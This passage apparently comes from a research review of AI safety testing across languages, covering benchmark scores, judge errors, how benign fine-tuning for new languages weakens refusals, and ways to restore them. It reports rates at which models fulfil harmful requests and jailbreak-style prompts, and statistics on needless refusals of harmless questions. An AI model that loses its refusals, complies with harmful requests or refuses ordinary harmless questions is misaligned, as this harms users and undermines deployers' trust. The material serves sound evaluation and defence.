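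GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the 60,000 answers safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. The unsafe share varied widely by model. It was 1.0% for Grok-3, 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.3% for Llama 4, 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini, 45.5% for Mistral 7B and 49.5% for Qwen1.5 7B. The last two are small models from around the start of 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri emphasise that a model's answers to a given prompt received the same label in all twelve languages only 12.8% of the time. This criterion is strict enough that a fairly consistent model could score this low. If a model's answers to a prompt received their usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, all twelve labels would agree in only about 12% of cases (0.84¹²). Their other consistency measure, calculated for each model, ranged from 58% for Mistral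 to 85% for Grok-3. Safe answers were more common in Hindi and Marathi, while refusals and ambiguous answers were more common in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

### Regional models compared in English

The Swiss team behind Apertus compared the model's first version with other European models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests in English. The percentage of requests fulfilled ranged from 6.0 for EuroLLM-9B, on which Amália is based, to 45.3 for Teuken-7B. Both are regional models of similar size, so the label "regional" predicts little about refusals, even in English. A low score in English also doesn't guarantee refusals in Polish or Greek.

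Teuken's developers had reported the opposite in *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), where they ranked an earlier version as the safest of the models they compared. Their test gives a model the beginning of a text and measures how often it continues with toxic language. Teuken did so 7.6% of the time, compared with over 19% for two other European models, Salamandra and Occiglot. Both results can be right, since a model can avoid toxic language and still carry out a harmful request. Azmi and colleagues rejected the Indonesian part of the toxicity test because it consists largely of news about subjects such as deaths and accidents.

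A HarmBench score can also combine direct requests with prompts that people wrote to get round refusals, and results on the two can differ widely. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the newer Swiss models, the 8-billion-parameter version fulfilled 1.3% of the direct requests and 31.5% of the others. The average was 26.5%, which implies that about five in six prompts were written to get round refusals. Deployers need the direct-request figure to judge the risk from ordinary users and the other figure to judge the risk from deliberate attacks.

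### What a score of zero can mean

Small tests can make a model look safer than it is. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 75 HarmBench requests to the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, a general model. A translation program turned the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small guard model, Llama Guard 3 1B, marked the answers. The whole test ran on a laptop in about two hours. The rates were:

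English: 0 / 75 = 0%

Other languages: 35 / 375 = 9.3%

The English result doesn't show that the model always answers such requests safely. Let p be the true unsafe-response rate. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer in 75 is (1 − p)⁷⁵. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)⁷⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/75) ≈ 3.9%

A common shortcut, 3 divided by the number of prompts, gives 4%. The Wilson interval, which Gaikwad used for smaller groups of prompts, gives a somewhat higher limit. With no unsafe answers, its upper end is z² / (n + z²), where n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

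3.84 / (75 + 3.84) ≈ 4.9%

So the true rate of unsafe answers in English could still be 4% to 5%. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a tester would need about 300 prompts with no unsafe answers.

The gap between English and the other languages is still hard to explain by chance. Gaikwad calculated that a difference this large would arise with a probability of 0.0013 if the rates were equal. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, although they respond to the same 75 requests in five languages. A simpler check compares each language with English separately. Five requests drew an unsafe answer in Tagalog, and all five drew a safe one in English. If the language made no difference, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go the other way. The chance that all five would be unsafe in Tagalog and safe in English is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. For Swahili and Bengali, with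 eight such requests each, it is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%.

Most of the unsafe answers outside English came from HarmBench's contextual requests, which include a passage of background text. The model gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 125 contextual requests (19%) and 11 of the 250 plain requests (4%). Each language had only 25 contextual requests, so the rates for single languages are very uncertain.

### Errors of automated judges

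Statistical tests like these assume that the judge is equally accurate in every language. Let p again be the true unsafe-response rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as unsafe. The test then shows

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If a judge wrongly flagged 9% of safe answers in Yoruba and none in English, a perfectly safe model would score 9% in Yoruba and 0% in English, which is close to what Gaikwad found. Gaikwad checked translation quality, which changed the rates by at most 2.4 points, but had no comparable check on the judge. No Yoruba speaker has read the six answers behind the 24% rate for contextual requests in Yoruba. Gaikwad calls the figures a lower bound because machine-translated prompts miss local forms of harm, but false alarms could inflate the figures, so the true rates may be higher or lower.

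Testers can measure a judge's errors by having people mark some of the same answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators mark 3,000. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If a is the share of answers on which two judges agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators had a kappa of 0.64, almost as high as the 0.67 among the annotators themselves. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was highest for Hindi, at 0.69, and lowest for Nepali, at 0.57. In a separate sample of 400 answers, GPT-4o marked 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe.

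In IndoSafety, Azmi and colleagues made a narrower check, comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones for 100 formal and 100 colloquial prompts. The two agreed closely, but the team did not check GPT-4o's verdicts in Javanese or Sundanese, where the regional models scored worst.

A crude scoring method can create much of the gap in refusals that a test finds between languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed general model, with 14 prompts each in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The model refused about 90% of the time in English and between 35% and 55% of the time in these four languages. But the program that counted refusals looked mainly for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could count a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance, a problem Faruna acknowledges. The English prompts were also blunt requests, while the others presented the same intent as history, folklore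 or role play, so the model may have responded to the framing as much as to the language.

### Translated prompts and local ones

Testers need both a plain translation and a local version of the same request to separate the effect of language from that of wording. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) made such pairs in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations, then rewrote them with local references and phrasing. The team tested three general models (Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5) and one regional model (AfriqueQwen), all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

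The team mainly measured signals inside the models instead of counting unsafe answers. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. Let r be the average list for harmful English prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier research links this difference with refusal. Let d be the same difference in another language. The share of the English signal that remains is

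(r · d) / (r · r)

where the dot stands for multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in Hausa move the model's internal state as far in the refusal direction as English ones do.

In the three general models, the share was below 10% for every language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. Some values were negative. The plain and local versions of a prompt differed by about 3 percentage points at most, so the language mattered far more than the wording. This evidence is indirect, because a weak internal signal doesn't prove that a model will comply. The team also estimated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, which averaged 1.05% for plain translations and 1.15% for local versions. That measure misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

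Other tests don't show a consistent effect of local wording either. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives HarmBench results for the first Apertus models. The smaller model gave more harmful answers to local versions of the prompts than to translations (12.2% against 10.1%), while the larger model gave fewer (6.0% against 13.0%).

Local prompts matter more when the harm is local. On the Indonesian subjects that Azmi and colleagues added, SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 25% of formal prompts and 55% of Sundanese ones. A translated English collection would have contained none of these prompts. But the score then depends on what the testers consider harmful, as with the SeaLLMs team's political examples. For example, a model fails if it discusses Papuan independence sympathetically.

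### Over-refusal and weak language ability

IndoSafety, like Amália's tests, includes no harmless prompts, so Gemma 2's good score could come with many needless refusals. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri included harmless questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is. Mistral refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi, Qwen1.5 refused 33.6% in Hindi, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. Mistral also had one of the highest rates of unsafe answers, so frequent refusals don't show that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

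Weak language ability can look like safety too. Gaikwad included 25 requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, but dropped them from the results. Llama reproduced English lyrics but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Counting those failures as safe answers would have raised the model's safety score because its Yoruba was poor. The protection would also disappear once a developer improved the model's Yoruba.

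Poor ability can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In IndicSafe, only 4.55% of Qwen1.5's answers counted as safe, although a quarter of the prompts were harmless. Even if all the safe answers were to harmless prompts, they would cover only about 18% of those prompts. The judge was told to count factual errors as unsafe, so many of the "unsafe" answers were probably just wrong.

Native speakers can tell these cases apart by reading the answers. Oppong and colleagues did so and found that AfriqueQwen copied prompts and inserted Bible verses in Twi, while Qwen2.5 slipped into French, Wolof or Yoruba. Such output shows little about whether the models refuse harmful requests. But other answers were clear safety failures. AfriqueQwen complied with harmful requests in English, a language it handled well, and Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The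 team decided against having a language model count unsafe answers because they considered such counts unreliable for languages in which the output is so unstable.

Azmi and colleagues left out two Indonesian models, Cendol and Komodo, because their answers were too poor to evaluate. This keeps gibberish out of the scores, but people can still download both models. Testers could keep weak models in the comparison by adding harmless questions of similar difficulty in each language. A model that answers those well but declines the harmful ones is refusing them rather than failing to understand them.

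## Experiments on what language adaptation does to refusals

Comparing a finished model such as SahabatAI with its parent, Gemma 2, can't show which step of the adaptation made it less safe. In a controlled experiment, researchers train copies of one chat model on data they have chosen, then give the same harmful requests to the original and the copies. Any difference in their results then comes from the training, apart from chance and scoring errors.

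### Why harmless training can change refusals

Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as recipes, summaries or maths problems. It raises the probability of the answers in that data. The data contains no harmful requests, so the training doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse them, but it does change parameters that the refusals depend on.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let L be the training loss, which falls as the model learns to give the example answers, and let R be the logarithm of the probability that the model refuses one particular harmful request. ∇L and ∇R are the lists of slopes of L and R, with one slope for each parameter. A small training step of size η changes the parameters by −η∇L, so the refusal changes by about

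ΔR ≈ −η (∇R · ∇L)

The refusal becomes less likely if the dot product is positive and more likely if it is negative. The same examples produce different slopes in Hindi and in English, so the language of the data can affect the size and even the direction of the change. The formula covers one step and one request, so it can't predict the result of a whole training run.

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary English instructions. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a second collection, produced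 slightly smaller increases. Both models are now old, but *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect in Llama 2 and Mistral after training on maths, film-review sentiment and code.

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier behaviour as it learns something new. The other is a conflict between helping and refusing, since nearly every example in an ordinary instruction set trains the model to do what the user asks.

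*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists further explanations from recent research. Safety tuning may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the parameters, and the much larger amount of pretraining data may make the model return towards its earlier behaviour. The explanation about the first few tokens fits benign fine-tuning well, because a refusal usually begins with a standard phrase, while a helpful example begins with the answer itself. Training on helpful examples therefore makes openings other than refusals more likely.

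Two experiments support the idea that shallow safety training is easier to lose. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) taught models different styles of safe answer and then trained them on 10,000 benign instructions. Fixed refusals faded fastest, while answers that explained why a request was harmful lasted longest. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), tuning on school maths problems nearly quadrupled the share of harmful requests that succeeded against ordinary models, but raised it only marginally for models with safety built into pretraining. A team that adapts another company's model can't build safety into pretraining, because that stage is already finished.

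Learning a new language may be enough to weaken a model's safety. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) found that benign fine-tuning on new languages had this effect, even when the language was invented, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026).

### One thousand examples in nine languages

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test so far. The team used six chat models: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 English examples in the style of Dolly, and the team checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Because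 the content is the same in all nine languages, differences in results between languages should come from the language or the translation.

The team trained each copy on one language with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. It repeated each run with three random seeds and with either one or three passes through the data, which produced 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 tuned models. Another 27 used a milder setting that gave the LoRA changes a quarter of the weight. Including the six originals, there were 357 models in total.

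All the models answered SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language each was tuned for. Native speakers checked all the machine-translated requests and rewrote the inaccurate ones. A translation model translated the non-English answers into English, and a judge model classified whether each answer fulfilled the request. The compliance rate is the share of answers that did.

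The clearest warning for regional developers came from Gemma-3-4B, which fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after one pass through the Portuguese examples as it had before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell after tuning in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English would probably have seen no problem.

The table gives the average compliance rates, in percent, of the three smallest models after one pass through the data. "Mild" and "main" are the two LoRA settings.

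| Model | Tuned in | English: before | Mild | Main | Tuning language: before | Mild | Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
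| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

For Gemma-3-1B, tuned and tested in Portuguese, the ratio is

60.3 / 17.7 ≈ 3.4

The effect doesn't depend on the stronger setting, since the ratio in the milder one is 42.5 / 17.7 ≈ 2.4. The rise of 42.6 percentage points is also too large to be chance, because with 440 requests the standard error of a rate near 60% is about 2.3 points. Llama's change from 34.5% to 35.0% after mild English tuning is too small to distinguish from chance.

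Results differed for other models. Compliance fell in every row for Qwen3-0.6B. Llama-3.2-3B complied more often in English regardless of the tuning language, but its compliance in the tuning language itself rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. For Llama-3.2-1B in Hindi, compliance rose slightly under mild tuning but fell from 23.0% to 13.7% under the main setting. A developer therefore can't assume that another team's result will hold for its own model, language or training settings.

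Hawkins and colleagues also compared how much each model's compliance changed in its tuning language with how much English tuning changed it in English. In about two thirds of cases, compliance grew more in the other language. But they compared ratios, and most models started from a lower rate outside English, so the same percentage-point rise produces a larger ratio. Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Hindi grew by a factor of 2.5 after Hindi tuning, while its compliance in English grew by a factor of 2.2 after English tuning. In percentage points, it rose less in Hindi (25) than in English (35). The result is good evidence that English tests miss large relative changes, but weaker evidence that tuning in other languages does more damage in absolute terms.

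### Ability and refusals

Hawkins and colleagues checked whether models might comply more often simply because they had become more capable of answering. They ran a short version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found no consistent link between score and compliance. Compliance rose along with the score in Gemma-3-1B and, more weakly, in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while the score fell. In the remaining models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed level.

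The team also measured perplexity (how well a model predicts ordinary text) in each tuning language. Only tuning in Irish changed it consistently. Better Portuguese is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in Portuguese compliance, though perplexity doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions. The team tested harmless requests in English, so the results don't show whether the tuned models also became more willing to answer harmless requests in Portuguese.

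A drop in compliance with harmful requests doesn't prove that a model is safer either. Qwen3-0.6B also fulfilled fewer harmless requests after tuning, which suggests that the model was breaking down. In a limited set of runs with five training passes, compliance often dropped to zero, which the team attributes to a collapse in ability. A developer who saw only the safety score would have mistaken the broken model for the safest one.

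The amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict the change in compliance. Hawkins and colleagues compared this change with a published ranking of how well-resourced each language is. For Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, compliance in the tuning language grew more when that language had more resources, with significant correlations of 0.70 (p = 0.035) and 0.84 (p = 0.005). But the team calculated 12 such correlations, each over only nine languages. Neither result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.004 to guard against chance findings among many tests.

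### Changes inside the models

To look for a cause, the team measured the same kind of internal signal as Oppong and colleagues: the average representation of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones, here with 44 of each. If v is this difference, the change caused by tuning is

Δv = v(after) − v(before)

The researchers measured the boundary between harmful and harmless requests about four fifths of the way through each model's layers, then reduced the results to two dimensions, which retained 65% to 78% of the variation. The distance from the starting point shows how far tuning had moved the boundary.

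The relationship between the size of the movement and compliance differed across models. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance, and larger movements went with more refusals. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small movements went with extra refusals, and larger ones with a return towards the original compliance rate. The two smallest models from those families showed no consistent pattern. English tuning caused the largest movement in five of the six models, yet often left compliance closest to its original rate.

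Hawkins and colleagues conclude that small changes can leave a model uncertain about a request, and that some model families then tend to comply while others tend to refuse. This fits the data but remains a hypothesis. Distance doesn't capture direction, so two models can move equally far and end up in different places. The team found that English-tuned models moved to a separate region from the others. To test the explanation, researchers would have to shift the boundary directly and see whether compliance changed. The requests were also in English, so the analysis can't explain the fourfold rise in Portuguese.

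### Whether languages share the same refusals

An earlier study, *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024), seems to conflict with these results. In it, Poppi, Yong and colleagues suggest that the information a model uses for safety is language-agnostic, or shared across languages. They fine-tuned two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on harmful examples in a single language, and refusals weakened in all nine languages they tested. The parameters most involved also overlapped more across languages than in a comparison with harmless data. If languages share refusals in this way, it is surprising that the language of harmless training data matters so much.

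Much of the conflict disappears if the claim is only that languages share some of the parameters behind refusals. Training in one language should then affect the others, and Hawkins and colleagues found that Portuguese and Hindi tuning more than doubled Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English. But languages may depend on the shared parameters to different degrees. Poppi and colleagues themselves found only partial overlap, and a model they tuned in Chinese gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese.

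The training data probably accounts for much of the rest. Harmful examples directly train a model to comply, whatever their language. Harmless examples affect refusals only as a side effect, so smaller differences between languages can determine the result. In the formula above, the dot product is reliably large and positive for harmful data, but may be small and of either sign for harmless data. Model size may matter too, since Hawkins and colleagues found smaller changes in their 3- and 4-billion-parameter models than in their smallest ones. Training the same models on both kinds of data, and evaluating them with the same judge, could separate these explanations.

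Poppi and colleagues also tested a case much closer to ordinary language adaptation, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that volunteers had fine-tuned on Turkish instructions. It gave harmful answers to only 2.9% of Turkish requests and 0.9% of English ones, so adaptation doesn't always destroy refusals. However, the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if both automatic judges agreed, which lowers the rates, and they gave no Turkish rate for the original Llama.

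### Larger models and more training data

Hawkins and colleagues also tested three larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but only in English and Hindi, and only with the mild setting. Compliance fell in the two Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose on the English test, and English tuning raised it more than Hindi tuning did. These results resemble those of the smaller models, but they don't cover Gemma models or Portuguese, where the smaller Gemma models changed so much.

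*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) used far more data, training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 70,000 to 80,000 instruction examples in each of Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The resulting models were the starting point for a repair method. Shin and Hwang tested them on MultiJail, the set of harmful requests that the SeaLLMs team had used. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses before and after this training, according to two automatic judges.

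| Model | Language | Gemma 3 27B as judge | Qwen3Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 37.8 → 57.9 | 36.1 → 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali | 42.8 → 50.0 | 36.6 → 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swahili | 55.9 → 58.5 | 14.7 → 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Telugu | 47.4 → 49.3 | 42.8 → 41.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Korean | 10.7 → 44.6 | 11.0 → 40.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Bengali | 32.0 → 36.8 | 17.0 → 20.1 |
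| Qwen3 8B | Swahili | 72.9 → 73.4 | 27.2 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Telugu | 50.0 → 52.8 | 33.5 → 41.2 |

The rate rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Most of the increases were small, and one percentage point on the 315-request test is about three answers. In Korean, however, the rate rose by about 20 points for Llama and about 30 for Qwen. The team trained Llama with a learning rate (the size of each training step) at least six times as high in Korean as in the other languages, which could explain its larger increase there. But Qwen's learning rate was the same in Korean, Bengali and Telugu, and its largest increase was still in Korean.

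Shin and Hwang used different datasets for different languages, so the Korean result may come from the data rather than the language. It may also have occurred because Qwen gave few unsafe answers in Korean before the training, so its refusals could fall further than in Swahili, where the Gemma judge already rated 73% of its answers unsafe.

The two judges' ratings for Swahili differ so much that the level of risk remains unknown. Gemma rated 72.9% of the original Qwen's answers unsafe, while Qwen3Guard rated 27.2% unsafe. Both judges' ratings show that the Korean models became much less safe. Comparing the same model before and after training is more reliable than comparing its score with another team's. On MultiJail in Bengali, for example, Poppi and colleagues' strict method gave their Turkish-tuned Llama a rate of 7.4%, while Shin and Hwang's judges gave the original Llama 37% and 43%.

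### Continued pretraining on a new language

Many regional developers train their models on billions of tokens of ordinary text, which none of these experiments did. A developer who starts from a base model, as the Amália team did, has few trained refusals to lose. The risk of losing refusals is greater when continued pretraining starts from a chat model. SEA-LION's developers continued pretraining a Llama chat model on 200 billion tokens but reported no refusal tests.

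Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and measured how toxic its output was. The toxicity score rose from 0.22 to 5.74 with Chinese prompts but hardly changed with English prompts (0.03 to 0.05). The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety tuning, scored 24.80 in Chinese, so the adapted model had kept much of the effect of its safety tuning.

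Part of the increase in the Chinese figures may reflect how the toxicity classifier scores Chinese text. The classifier came from an English dataset, and in a separate test the original chat model answered 99% of Chinese prompts in English, while the adapted model answered 84% in Chinese. Like Teuken's toxicity test, the score doesn't measure refusals.

Li and Lee compared training methods and found that LoRA's effect on safety depended on the learning rate. With a low rate, the model's Chinese toxicity score was only 0.79, but it still answered most Chinese prompts in English. With a rate ten times higher, it answered 91% of them in Chinese, and its toxicity score rose to 7.97, higher than after full training. LoRA therefore does not always change safety less than full training does. When a LoRA experiment finds little change in safety, the model may also have learned little of the language,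 so the result may not apply to real adaptation.

More recent work has tested safety after continued pretraining, mainly to evaluate repair methods. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), which introduces ElChat, includes safety among its tests of chat models adapted with plain text in a new language. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) also covers chat models adapted this way, but its safety tests were in English. The results for Gemma-3-4B show that English compliance can stay level or fall while compliance in the new language rises sharply, so testing only in English isn't enough.

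Many developers include safety examples in their tuning data, as the Amália team did, which should help preserve refusals. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately left such examples out, so their figures describe what can happen when a developer relies on the original model's refusals and adds no safety examples.

### Errors from machine translation

Machine translation introduced errors into both the training data and the scoring in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment. Native speakers checked a tenth of the translated training examples and judged 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Irish-tuned models often behaved differently from the rest, possibly because of the poor data. When answers were translated back for scoring, 91% to 99% kept their meaning in six languages, but only 74% did in Irish and Tagalog.

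Scoring errors matter less in a before-and-after comparison, provided that they stay constant. In the earlier formula for judge errors, s was the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f its rate of false alarms. If tuning moves the true compliance rate from p₁ to p₂, the observed change is

(s − f)(p₂ − p₁)

As long as s is larger than f, the errors shrink the change but can't reverse it. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, for example, a true rise of 20 points would be measured as 16 points. The ratio is less reliable, because false alarms raise both rates and make a fourfold increase look smaller.

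If tuning changes the language or style a model writes in, the translation program and the judge may also make different mistakes. To detect this, native speakers would have to mark a sample of answers from before and after tuning. Hawkins and colleagues' reviewers checked whether the back-translations kept their meaning, but nobody reported a separate check of the judge's verdicts in each language.

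The team has published its training examples and translated requests, so a developer working in Portuguese, Hindi or Tagalog can run the same comparison on their own model. For Thai, Tamil or Javanese, someone would first have to translate and check the 440 requests.

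## Methods for restoring safety in the target language

A chat model may refuse a harmful request in Indonesian but answer it in Javanese. The most direct fix is to train the model on safety examples in the target language, but someone has to write or translate them. Other methods transfer refusals from English, either by combining models or by changing the training objective. Developers can also leave the chat model unchanged and use a guard model to screen its inputs and outputs.

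### Tuning on local safety data

Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2, the least safe model in their comparison, directly on Indonesian safety data. Their training set, IndoSafety-Train, contains the 2,014 formal Indonesian prompts outside their 500-prompt test set. GPT-4o wrote the answers, following instructions to reject prejudice firmly, decline requests where necessary, and give an explanation even when declining. The team used LoRA and made a single pass through the data. The dataset is small compared with the 478,000 pairs of answers that the Amália team used for preference optimisation alone.

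The team later retrained SEA-LION 3 and SeaLLMs 3 on the same data. The table gives the percentage of answers to the 500 test prompts that GPT-4o judged unsafe, before and after retraining.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 | 40.2 → 7.0 | 32.8 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 9.0 | 35.6 → 9.0 |
| SEA-LION 3 | 11.0 → 3.4 | 14.0 → 4.2 | 25.0 → 11.0 | 25.8 → 14.2 |
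| SeaLLMs 3 | 7.2 → 5.8 | 9.2 → 2.8 | 14.0 → 7.0 | – |

Every rate of unsafe answers fell, and every drop was statistically significant except the one for SeaLLMs 3 in formal Indonesian. The training data contained no Javanese or Sundanese, so the improvement in those languages carried over from Indonesian. For Sailor2, the number of unsafe answers fell by 83% in formal Indonesian, 77% in Javanese and 75% in Sundanese.

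The carry-over was weaker for SEA-LION, with falls of 69%, 56% and 45%. Its unsafe-response rates in Sundanese and formal Indonesian both fell after retraining, but the Sundanese rate went from 2.3 times the Indonesian rate to 4.2 times. A developer who serves Sundanese speakers therefore still has to test in Sundanese, and probably has to add Sundanese examples. The three languages are also related and share many words, so these results are weak evidence of whether safety training in Hindi would carry over to Tamil, which belongs to a different language family.

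The training worked best on requests that a model should refuse. Before retraining, Sailor2 gave unsafe answers in Javanese to 36% of the 125 test requests for help with illegal or unethical acts or with disinformation. Afterwards, it did so for 3%. It improved less on the 54 prompts that tend to draw false or misleading statements, where unsafe answers in formal Indonesian fell from 33 to 15. A few thousand examples can teach a model to refuse, but not the facts it needs to answer these prompts correctly.

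Azmi and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged ordinary abilities. On six Indonesian tests of knowledge, culture and reasoning, Sailor2's scores fell by at most 0.9 points. SEA-LION's fell by up to 2.8 points, with the largest drop on a test of choosing the right ending for a story. But these are multiple-choice tests, so they can't show whether a retrained model has started to refuse harmless questions. This could happen because every prompt in IndoSafety-Train is harmful.

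Users would probably see a smaller improvement than the experiment measured, for two reasons. The training and test prompts come from the same collection, and a language model generated many of them in batches from the same examples, so some test prompts may closely resemble training prompts. GPT-4o also wrote the training answers and then judged the results, and a judge may favour answers in its own style. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from 40% to 7%, but a test with new prompts and human judges would give a better estimate of the remaining risk.

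### Filtered preference data in Hindi

Developers who can't pay people to write safety data often translate existing English data. This can introduce errors, as it did in Hawkins and colleagues' Irish examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Paul and colleagues dealt with this problem in Hindi. Paul's team translated preference data with Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model, because standard translation programs corrupt code, formulas and web links. They discarded translations that scored poorly for quality, then trained a model first on example answers and then with direct preference optimisation.

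Lemofouet and colleagues' model, trained on 40,000 filtered examples, matched or beat one trained on 200,000 unfiltered examples. A developer could therefore spend part of the budget on checking translations and train on a fifth of the data. The researchers describe the outcome only as "alignment performance" and don't give unsafe-response rates, so the study is good evidence for filtering preference data in general but doesn't establish that the filtered data made Hindi answers safer.

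In another study in their review, Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one that built SeaLLMs 3) trained open multilingual models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on unfiltered data raised the success rate of attempts to get round refusals by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous. Filtering out the ambiguous answers reduced this effect. Developers who train models on refusals should therefore check the answers as well as the translations.

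Pairs of answers are also hard to collect in some languages. For Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore, Lim and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. Lemofouet and colleagues report that combining this with ordinary fine-tuning reduced toxicity by 99%, but they give no refusal rates.

### Safety data built from templates

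Translating safety data has another difficulty, which is that well-tuned models often refuse to translate harmful requests. They may also keep the foreign names and organisations when they do translate. *How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October 2026 by a team at ETH Zurich, presents a method for producing large amounts of local safety data automatically. It has five steps:

1. A language model replaces the dangerous terms in an English request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance.
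2. A second model checks that the resulting template makes sense.
3. The first model translates the template and writes two paraphrases in the new language.
4. It fills the blanks with general harmful terms, with local ones such as a group or event from the country concerned, or with harmless ones.
5. The second model checks the finished requests.

The harmless versions have the same sentence structure as the harmful ones, so a model trained on both can't do well by refusing every sentence with a particular structure.

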